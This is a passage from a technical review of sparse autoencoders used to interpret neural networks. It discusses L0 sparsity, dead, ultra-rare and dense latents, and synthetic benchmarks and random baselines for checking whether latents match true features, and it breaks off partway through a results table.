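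*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each latent to make counts of which latents fire together reproducible. Each threshold is set using 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the batch rule. Since mean L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, it also stays close to its training value of 64 on similar text, though the number of latents that fire on a given input may change.

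Switching the activation rule after training can also affect the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold in trained autoencoders. The threshold performed as well as TopK when it gave an L0 below the training value, but worse when it gave a higher L0. The gap disappeared when they trained with two values of k at once.

To compare emotions, the speech study counts a latent as active in an utterance if it fires on any token. An utterance of 50 tokens could then activate up to 1,600 latents, although no token activates more than 32. This count is reasonable for studying a quality that lasts a whole sentence, but it is not comparable with a per-token L0.

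### Published values in proportion

An L0 of 100 can be small or large depending on what it is compared with. The table gives mean L0, or k where the design fixes it, as a share of both the dictionary width F and the input dimension D, the number of values in each activation vector. It includes the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, which Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024, for historical context. The current examples include Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), an open collection of TopK autoencoders from Alibaba's Qwen team.

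| Autoencoder | L0 | F | L0 / F | D | L0 / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | under 300 | 1,048,576 | under 0.03% | undisclosed | unknown |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | under 300 | 33,554,432 | under 0.0009% | undisclosed | unknown |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 2.1 million | 0.003% | not given | unknown |
| Gemma 3, lowest target, widest | 10 | about 1 million | 0.001% | not given | unknown |
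| Gemma 3, highest target, narrowest | 150 | about 16,000 | 0.9% | not given | unknown |
| Speech model | 32 | 4,096 | 0.8% | 1,280 | 2.5% |
| Spatial reasoning | 219–301 | 114,688 | 0.19–0.26% | 3,584 | 6.1–8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 65,536 | 0.08% | 4,096 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 81,920 | 0.12% | 5,120 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, wide | 100 | 131,072 | 0.08% | 2,048 | 4.9% |

The last two rows have the same L0, but their order depends on which share is compared. The wide autoencoder for Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a smaller share of its dictionary than the other autoencoder, but about two and a half times as many latents per dimension of the vector it reconstructs.

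Comparing L0 with D is useful because an autoencoder can reconstruct its input without any sparsity once L0 reaches D. *SAEBench* includes a baseline that treats the principal components of the activations as latents, which gives perfect reconstruction with an L0 of about D. Gao and colleagues saw problems well below D. In GPT-2 small, where D is 768, raising k at first helped latents match known concepts and made the effects of removing a latent sparser. At k = 512, two thirds of D, both measures got worse and many latents fired very often. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, an L0 of 512 would still leave 98.4% of latents at zero, so comparing L0 with F would not reveal these problems.

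Every L0 / D in the table is below 10%, far from that regime. But a lower share isn't necessarily better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

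## Latents that never fire and latents that fire almost always

In an autoencoder with an L0 of 32, the latents' firing frequencies add up to 32, but L0 doesn't determine how that total is divided among them. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three training methods at this L0. The median latent fired on 0.43% of tokens with standard TopK, on 1.10% with a method that trains on the language model's output, and on 0.24% with one that uses the language model's gradients. Although the gradient method had the lowest median, it also produced the most latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.

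### How many inputs it takes to call a latent dead

If a latent fires with frequency p and the inputs are independent, the chance that it stays silent on all N of them is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires once in ten million inputs has a 99% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000. The chance falls to about 90% in a sample of one million, 37% in ten million and close to zero in 100 million.

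Some researchers use a different window from the ten million tokens that Anthropic's team and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI chose. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) tests trained autoencoders on 100,000 held-out inputs and uses a window of 256,000 during training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) uses five million inputs from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Bricken and colleagues restarted latents that had not fired in 12,500 training steps of 8,192 inputs each, or about 102 million inputs.

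| Rule | Inputs without firing | Frequency at which a latent has an even chance of looking dead |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, testing | 100,000 | 1 in 144,000 |
| Simon and colleagues, training | 256,000 | 1 in 369,000 |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | 5 million | 1 in 7.2 million |
| Anthropic; Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 1 in 14 million |
| Bricken and colleagues, restarting | 102 million | 1 in 148 million |

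The first and last rules differ by a factor of about a thousand. Simon and colleagues chose 100,000 because the share of dead latents stopped falling at about that sample size in each kind of model they checked. Other researchers can repeat this check by plotting the number of dead latents against the number of inputs. If the curve is still falling at the largest sample size, some of the latents counted as dead do fire, but rarely.

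Real inputs are not independent, which makes rare latents even easier to miss. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens in a row whenever a document is in a particular unusual language. If the latent fires on one in ten million tokens on average, such a document appears once in a billion tokens. A sample of ten million consecutive tokens then has a 99% chance of missing it.

The weather study may have a similar problem. GraphCast produces 40,962 vectors for each snapshot of the atmosphere, so five million vectors cover only 122 snapshots, or about a month at four snapshots a day. If the vectors reach the autoencoder in calendar order, a latent for a seasonal pattern could count as dead for part of every year.

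In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) call a latent "almost dead" if it fires on fewer than one token in 100,000. This definition includes no sample size, but researchers still need a large sample to apply it. In 100,000 tokens, a latent exactly at the cut-off fires once on average and has a 37% chance of not firing at all. A latent that fires twice as often is not "almost dead", but it still has a 14% chance of not firing in a sample of that size and being counted as fully dead.

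The activation rule also affects the count. Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents at k = 128. When they lowered k to 64 and 32 without retraining, the number of almost-dead latents rose. Some increase is expected because the firing frequencies add up to k, so lowering k from 128 to 32 cuts the average frequency from 0.20% to 0.05%. But significantly more latents stayed above the cut-off when the autoencoder had been trained to reconstruct well at every k up to 128.

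### The cluster of ultra-rare latents

In some early autoencoders, most latents were neither clearly dead nor useful. Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of their latents' firing frequencies on a logarithmic axis, and many had two peaks. In one example, the left peak was at about one token in ten million and the right peak at about one in 100,000. They informally judged almost all the latents in the right peak to be interpretable, and almost none in the left peak.

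Bricken and colleagues considered the ultra-rare latents dead in practice because more of them stopped firing as training continued. A count of dead latents could still miss some of them, depending on the sample, so two teams using different samples could report very different numbers of dead latents for the same autoencoder.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work on another one-layer language model and summarized the results in a comment published with the paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these ultra-rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, so they detected nearly the same thing, although their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of them fired together.

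Such a cluster barely affects mean L0. If it makes up half of a dictionary of 16,384 latents, its 8,192 members together add less than 0.82 to the mean. But an input that activates 95% of them would have an L0 of at least 7,782. As in matrix C, the problem appears only in the rows, because each of these latents looks extremely selective in its own column.

Nanda retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point and found the same shared encoder direction, which suggested that it reflected something real in the language model, but he could not interpret it. Forcing the autoencoder to avoid that direction produced another ultra-rare cluster along a new direction.

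Anthropic's team later proposed a more mundane explanation. The original autoencoders subtracted the decoder bias from each input before encoding it. Some of the language model's neurons were only weakly active across the whole dataset, so after the subtraction each had a nearly constant, nonzero value. A latent can put weights of the opposite sign on these neurons, which lowers its score by about the same amount on every input, much like a more negative bias. When the L1 penalty pushes a latent to fire less, training increases the magnitude of these weights.

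On this account, the penalty suppressed the ultra-rare latents before their decoder directions became useful. They share an encoder direction because training suppressed them all in the same way. This would also explain why the direction reappeared in a new training run, since the weakly active neurons are part of the language model and are the same each time. The team confirmed some implications of this account on larger models, but presented it as a possible explanation.

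### What later training methods changed

By April 2024, fewer than 1% of the latents in Anthropic's autoencoders were dead at the end of training, measured over ten million inputs, and the team no longer needed to restart any. The team now initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised the sparsity penalty from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training, and no longer subtracted the decoder bias from the input. It did not test every change separately, so its results don't show which ones mattered.

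Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents missed. These measures left only 7% of latents dead in a dictionary of 16 million, whereas up to 90% died without such measures. In the same year, however, most latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

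These methods work better on some models than on others. When Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure. They attribute the difference to a few dimensions of the activation vectors, which in some models have large values that hardly change from one input to the next.

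For example, suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Before training, the encoder weights are random and the biases are zero. If one latent has a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension and another has a weight of −0.01, that dimension adds 10 to the first latent's score on every input and subtracts 10 from the second's. The other dimensions together typically change each score by only about 1, so the first latent is positive on every input and the second on none.

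In general, if μ is the average activation vector and $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of latent i, the score splits into a constant part and a varying part:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu \;+\; w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The balance between the two depends on

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With D dimensions and random weight vectors of length 1, the constant part is spread over the latents with a standard deviation of about $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{D}$. The varying part has a typical standard deviation over inputs of $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{D}$. D cancels when one is divided by the other, so the ratio is γ whatever the size of the model.

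Over N inputs, the varying part reaches a maximum of about C standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$, which is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. A latent never scores above zero if its constant part is too negative for the varying part to overcome:

$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent also has to rank among the k highest of F scores on at least one input. When γ is large, the constant parts largely decide the ranking, so the score a latent needs is almost the same on every input. That score lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/F)$ standard deviations above the average constant part, which gives

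$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For k = 64 and F = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42. With γ = 1, the two formulas give Φ(−4.26), or 0.001%, and Φ(−1.84), or 3.3%. With γ = 15, they give Φ(−0.28), or 39%, and Φ(2.14), or 98.4%. In each pair, the second percentage includes the first, because a latent that never scores above zero can't reach the higher threshold either.

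| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 | Live latents | Average firing frequency of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3.3% | about 7,920 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% | about 134 | 48% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 | 100% |

(The second formula is only rough at γ = 1, because it assumes that the ranking hardly changes between inputs. In simulations it became accurate above a γ of about 3.)

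The last column is the average firing frequency of the live latents, which is 64, the sum of the firing frequencies, divided by the number of live latents. In all three rows, L0 is 64 on every input and 99.2% of the activations are zero. Yet at γ = 15 the average live latent fires on almost half of the inputs, and as γ grows further, the same 64 latents fire on every input, as in matrix B. L0 can't be used to detect this because it is fixed by construction.

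Unlike latents in the ultra-rare cluster, most of these never score above zero even on a much larger sample. At γ = 15, the share of latents that never do is about 40% on 10,000 inputs and about 38% on a million.

To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues first generated artificial activations with a chosen γ. The share of dead latents before training rose with γ every time. They also compared γ with the share of dead latents in 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.89 when "dead" meant never reaching the top k, and 0.82 when it meant never scoring above zero. Layers of the same model are often similar, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be, but the relationship also held within families of models.

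The correlations depend on rescaling every activation vector to the same length before measuring γ, as Simon and colleagues did. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61, because its layers with the largest constant offsets also had the most variable vector lengths. Rescaling is reasonable because, with zero biases, a vector's length doesn't affect which latents rank highest on it. The formula for latents that never score above zero overestimates their number when extreme activations are common. In some layers of protein models, the true number was 5–15% lower than predicted.

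If the constant part causes the deaths, subtracting μ from the inputs should prevent them. Before training, this subtraction reduced the share of dead latents from 83% to near zero on ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. An autoencoder can in principle learn the same correction through its bias, but this can take too long to be practical. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. With the bias frozen, latents that had never scored above zero stayed dead permanently.

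The auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents, but less than subtracting the mean did. In one layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, compared with about 25% with the auxiliary loss and almost none with the mean subtracted. The additional live latents were also useful. With the mean subtracted, a dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while a dictionary of 8,192 latents without the subtraction captured 73.

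On Evo1, a genomic model in which four of 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance, about 58% of the latents were still dead after training with the mean subtracted, because only latents aligned with a few directions could reach the top k. The problem is less serious for language models. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, and subtracting the mean made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia.

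Always-on latents can crowd out the rest of a dictionary, so the two groups are easy to confuse. MacMillan and Ouellette introduce "dead" features as a phenomenon in which a small set "activates for every example", leaving most of the dictionary unused. Their next paragraph defines a dead latent as one that has not appeared in the top k for five million inputs. Both descriptions could apply to the same autoencoder, but they refer to opposite latents, since the first counts a latent that fires on every input as dead. A figure for dead latents is therefore hard to interpret without the exact definition, including the number and type of inputs and the activation rule.

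### Dense latents in language models

Latents that fire very often also appear in language models, where constant offsets tend to be smaller. Sun and colleagues studied latents that fire more than 10% of the time, the usual cut-off, mainly in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B. The cut-off is arbitrary. In the early layers, for example, the number of latents just above 5% and 10% varied sharply from layer to layer, while the number above 20% did not.

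Researchers tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set the activations in that subspace to zero. A new autoencoder trained on the altered activations learned far fewer dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents still appeared. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

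Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other one, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 if both pairs of directions are nearly opposite or both are nearly identical, but they found no nearly identical latents. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a product above 0.9.

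A latent's activation can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two latents with opposite directions. If one fires on half of the inputs and the other fires on the other half, each has a firing frequency of 50%, and together they add 1 to mean L0, although they describe only one number.

Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent:

| Kind | What the latents track or do | Test |
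|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs between texts | pushing activations along the latent's direction changes the topic of the generated text |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | more than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in that subspace |
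| Alphabet | raise or lower the probability of tokens with the same first letter | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share the letter |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word class predicts firing well |
| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these signals are dense because they are present at every token. Every token has a position in its sentence, for example, and the model can use that position throughout the sentence to predict a full stop. Dense latents that track sentences and paragraphs were common before layer 10, while the alphabet latents became dense only at the end of the model, where the model chooses the next token.

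Context-binding latents are harder to interpret. One could mark passages about a casino in one text and passages about healthcare in another, while its opposite partner marked a competing topic. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along each direction and used another language model to judge which topic the generated text resembled. For that pair, 4% of cases were judged unclear when the second model was given examples from the same text, and 71% when it was given examples from other texts. The latent may therefore track the current topic without representing any particular one. But Sun and colleagues could not rule out that it represents something general they failed to identify.

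### Whether dense latents are training failures

Some researchers treat dense latents as a defect. Gao and colleagues also saw opposing pairs and interpreted them as a failure of optimization. Others have added penalties to the training loss to remove latents that fire often. The comparison of three methods with an L0 of 32 showed that density depends on the training method.

Anthropic found stronger evidence when it tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations, to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes. At a given L0, the new autoencoders recovered more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of frequent latents, the most frequent of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Changing the settings did not fix the problem. The new autoencoders looked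 better on a plot of L0 against performance, and the cause was visible only in the firing frequencies.

Dense latents disappeared when the autoencoder was retrained on activations with their subspace removed. This shows that they depend on something in the activations and are not a quota the autoencoder produces whatever its input. Training for longer did not get rid of them, since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

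But the experiment doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to a feature, because removing the whole subspace would eliminate the dense latents even if some didn't. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also point out that dense latents could span the right subspace but point in the wrong directions within it, because when several are active together, many combinations of them can reconstruct an input equally well.

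The control also does not rule out a simpler explanation, that dense latents might form along any direction that varies strongly on most inputs, whether or not the language model uses it. The control matched the number of latents, but the dense ones probably accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. A control that removed an equal share of the variance would be more informative. Some dense latents also point in nearly the same direction as the decoder bias, so they may partly represent a constant offset of the kind that Simon and colleagues studied.

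Interventions provide better evidence that the language model uses these directions. Sun and colleagues removed the information along several nullspace directions and measured how the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions changed. One pair of nullspace latents had a much larger effect than randomly chosen latents. This effect shrank a lot when they froze the model's final rescaling of its activations, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through that rescaling. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

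Both views can be true, because activations can contain signals that are present on nearly every token, while the training method influences how many latents represent them and how clearly. A pair of opposite latents may track a real quantity but encode it wastefully. The question is still open for most individual dense latents, because Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and examined mainly one language model.

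### How much of L0 comes from dense latents

A few dense latents can supply a large share of mean L0. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 latents has a mean L0 of 50. If 20 latents, in ten opposite pairs, each fire on 45% of inputs and another 30 each fire on 20%, together they contribute 9 + 6 = 15 active latents per input on average, or 30% of mean L0.

| Group | Latents | Firing frequency | Contribution to mean L0 |
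|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pairs | 20 | 45% | 9 |
| Other dense latents | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All the rest | 16,334 | 0.21% on average | 35 |

The 50 dense latents make up 0.3% of the dictionary but account for 30% of the activity. Someone who looks up the active latents on one input after another would keep finding members of this small group, and only about 35 of the 50 active latents on each input would be more selective. In a TopK autoencoder with k = 50, the dense latents would fill an average of 15 places per input, leaving 35 for the rest of the dictionary.

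Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents in a sparse autoencoder at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, which were 20% of the dense latents there. That implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they add more than 10.5 to mean L0.

Latents that fire almost always can also account for a negligible share of L0. In the X-ray autoencoder described earlier, the two most frequent latents together contributed 1.86 to an L0 of 256, or less than 1%.

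## Whether a correct L0 means correct latents: synthetic data and random baselines

An autoencoder can activate as many latents on each input as the input has features, even if none of its latents match those features. Nobody can check this directly on a language model, because nobody has a list of its features. Researchers therefore generate synthetic inputs by adding up feature directions they chose. They then know the true L0, which is the average number of features per input, and can compare each latent with the features.

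### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, A, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of A. In a second version of the data, A tended to be absent when the others were present, and the four latents picked up a negative component of A instead.

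In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, because texts about one rarely mention the other. Such negative correlations are very common in language, so the problem could affect nearly every latent.

The main experiment uses 50 features, again at right angles, in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. (Frequencies that fall steadily from 34.5% to 5% add up to about 9.9, so one of these published figures seems slightly off.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders at three values of L0:

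| L0 | Latents after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | all of them mix several features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | match the features exactly |
| 18 | many are correct, but others are mixtures |

In another experiment, L0 changed during training. An autoencoder that started at 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features. When one started at 2 and went up to 11, many of its latents stayed wrong. Both ended at the true L0, so measuring L0 alone couldn't have shown which one had learned the correct features.

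### Why the correct dictionary reconstructs worse

Mixing features lowers the reconstruction error when an autoencoder has too few latents to use. Suppose features P and Q are at right angles, each with a strength of 1, and Q is present on half of the inputs that contain P. The autoencoder may use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along P has a squared error of 0 when P is alone and 1 when Q is there too, which averages 0.5. If its direction tilts towards Q by an angle θ, the average error becomes

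$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term comes from inputs with P alone, where the tilt does harm, and the second from inputs with both. A tilt of about 32 degrees lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.19. With two latents per input, the correct directions would have no error at all, and tilting them couldn't improve on that. (A full autoencoder also has a decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of Q. This is probably why only correlated features mix.)

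To measure the effect, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder with the 50 correct directions in its encoder and decoder and limited its L0 to 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with an L0 of 5, whose latents were all wrong.

This undermines the usual way of comparing autoencoder designs, which is to plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design with the higher curve. On the synthetic data, the trained autoencoders reconstructed the input better than the correct one at every L0 below the true value. With an L0 of 1 or 2, they explained more than twice as much variance, although their latents barely resembled the features. A researcher relying on such a plot would reject a training method that produced the correct dictionary.

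The problem disappears when the SAE's L0 is at or above the true L0, where the correct dictionary reconstructs these noise-free inputs perfectly. But with a language model, nobody knows whether an SAE's L0 is below the true L0. So when BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK at the same L0, this shows that it compresses them more efficiently, but its latents may not be more accurate.

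### The decoder-projection score

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate the right L0 without knowing the features. If a latent tracks a single feature, its decoder direction should be nearly at right angles to any input that lacks the feature. A latent that mixes many features will overlap with many more inputs. The score measures this overlap:

1. Take a batch of b inputs and subtract the decoder bias from each.
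2. Compute the dot product of every input with every decoder direction, which gives b × F projections.
3. Put all of these projections in one list, sorted from largest to smallest.
4. Choose a number n well above any plausible L0, and read off the entry at position n × b.

For example, with two inputs, four latents and n = 2, the score is the fourth-largest of eight projections. A clean dictionary might give (3.0, 0.1, 0, −0.1) and (0, 2.5, 0.1, 0), for a score of 0.1. A dictionary of mixtures might give (2.6, 0.9, 0.7, −0.4) and (0.8, 2.4, −0.5, 0.6), for a score of 0.8.

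A researcher trains autoencoders at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest score. On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18, and it was nearly flat for L0 just above 11. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, was also lowest at 11.

On language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that n close to half the dictionary works best, and they mostly use n = 16,000 for dictionaries of 32,768 latents. At that setting, the score is close to the median projection. If the projections were spread symmetrically around zero, the score would be only about 0.03 standard deviations above zero, however wide the spread. So the score must depend mainly on whether the projections are lopsided or shifted away from zero, which doesn't quite fit the explanation above.

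### Results on language models

They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. As an independent check, they used a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as the topic of a text, from only a few latents.

In both models the score rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at around the same point. On the Llama layer the score also had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma it stayed nearly flat at higher values of L0, so the bend in the curve was more useful than the minimum. On layer 12, the BatchTopK autoencoders had their minimum between 200 and 250.

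Most of the open autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up have an L0 below 100, as do several of the published ones described earlier. They may not all be too sparse, since the right L0 could depend on the model, layer and dictionary width, and this experiment covers three layers at one width.

The case for a single correct L0 is less clear for JumpReLU autoencoders. On layer 12 of Gemma, their score rose little at high L0, where they were also much better at probing than BatchTopK autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. On the synthetic data, JumpReLU autoencoders had an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients. If L0 also plateaued on a language model, that would be some evidence about the activations, unlike a single L0 chosen by the experimenter.

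Different latents may also need different amounts of activity. At an L0 of 750, the BatchTopK projections had an even narrower peak around zero than at 200, but also a large group of high values. Some latents had probably become cleaner while others mixed features, which would mean that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the score as a guide for avoiding L0 values that are clearly too low, and they tested only data that fit the assumption that features are linear directions.

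### The correct L0 with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct L0 and number of latents, but three still found almost none of the features. Their synthetic data contain 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. In the first setting, each feature is active independently on 0.625% of inputs, so the true L0 is 20. In the second, the frequencies range from about three in a million to about 6%, and about 20 features are again active on average.

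All the autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. One was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct each input from the full dictionary and from several smaller sets of latents nested inside it. The table shows the share of features each autoencoder recovered. A feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction (Korznikov and colleagues use a cosine similarity above 0.8 in the BatchTopK example).

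| Autoencoder | Equal frequencies | Uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three autoencoders that failed in the first setting still explained about 67% of the variance, and all four explained about 71% in the second. It was impossible to tell from L0 or explained variance how many features the uneven-frequency autoencoders had found.

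TopK's success is odd if matching the number of active features is what matters. That number varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and is exactly 20 on only about 9% of inputs. TopK therefore used the wrong number of latents on most inputs, while BatchTopK could vary the number and failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of latents leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation.

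In the uneven setting, the autoencoders recovered mostly the common features, so the share of features recovered understates how well they do on a typical input. If the 43% that TopK recovered were exactly the most frequent features, they would account for nearly 99% of all feature activity, since each of the others would be active on fewer than one input in a thousand. For the other autoencoders, the same calculation gives only 50–60%. Someone looking for a rare concept would probably miss it with any of the four.

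### Interference between features

The two sets of synthetic data differ in how easily an encoder can tell which features are present. Features at right angles don't affect one another's scores. But 3,200 directions can't all be at right angles in 100 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. When 20 features of strength 1 are active, their overlaps add noise to every latent's score, with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45.

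This can make even a correct dictionary fail. If the encoder takes the dot product of the input with each true feature direction, features that are present score about 1 on average, with noise of 0.45 either way. Absent features score about 0 with the same noise, but there are 3,180 of them, so many score higher by chance than the features that are present. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 7 of the top 20 belong to features that are present. The L0 and the directions would be right, but most of the active latents would be wrong.

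It also helps explain why good reconstruction is weak evidence of correct latents in this setting. By a similar rough calculation, 3,200 random, untrained directions would explain about 64% of the variance if the encoder picked the best 20 for each input. The autoencoders that recovered almost none of the true features explained only slightly more.

*SynthSAEBench* lies between these two extremes. Its standard data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They include correlated features and a hierarchy in which, for example, a feature for one dog breed can be active only if the feature for dogs is.

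| Synthetic data | Features | Dimensions | True L0 | Interference, relative to a feature's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | about 0.45 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | about 0.21 |

(The last column is √(true L0 / dimensions) for the data with overlapping features, and it treats all features as equally strong.)

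The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso removed almost every obstacle except the choice of L0, and a wrong L0 was still enough to spoil the latents. Korznikov and colleagues set L0 correctly but left the interference in. Their features were independent, so correlation can't explain the failures. A real language model presumably has both correlated features and interference, in unknown proportions.

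*SynthSAEBench* also shows that the best L0 need not be the true one. The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because researchers expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. An L0 of 25 worked well for most designs, though it is well below the true value of 34. This may be because some of the 34 features active on average have no latent of their own, but the benchmark doesn't test this directly.

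In tests at L0 values from 15 to 45, the researchers treated each latent as a detector for the feature it resembled most. Raising L0 made the latents fire more often both when their features were present and when they were absent, and no setting avoided this trade-off. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines the two kinds of error, and 1 is perfect). Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so most of the information needed to detect the features was available to a simple linear detector.

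At the lowest L0, 15, the number of dead latents rose in the BatchTopK autoencoders and especially in the Matryoshka ones. Many of these latents counted as dead over a million inputs but still fired occasionally. They seem to be the main reason the Matryoshka scores drop at low L0. Autoencoders with different L0 values can therefore also differ in how much of their dictionary they use, so a researcher should check the firing frequencies before attributing a drop in scores to L0 itself.

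The benchmark has another example of good reconstruction with poor latents. Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the inputs even better, but its latents got worse.

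Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, with L0 at 20 and at 100. TopK again matched the features best. All four did better at 100, about three times the true L0, than at 20. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Without known features, one can still ask whether a trained autoencoder does better than one that wasn't allowed to learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

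- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so training can change a latent's threshold and its decoder direction but not the direction that the latent responds to.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

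The table shows the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
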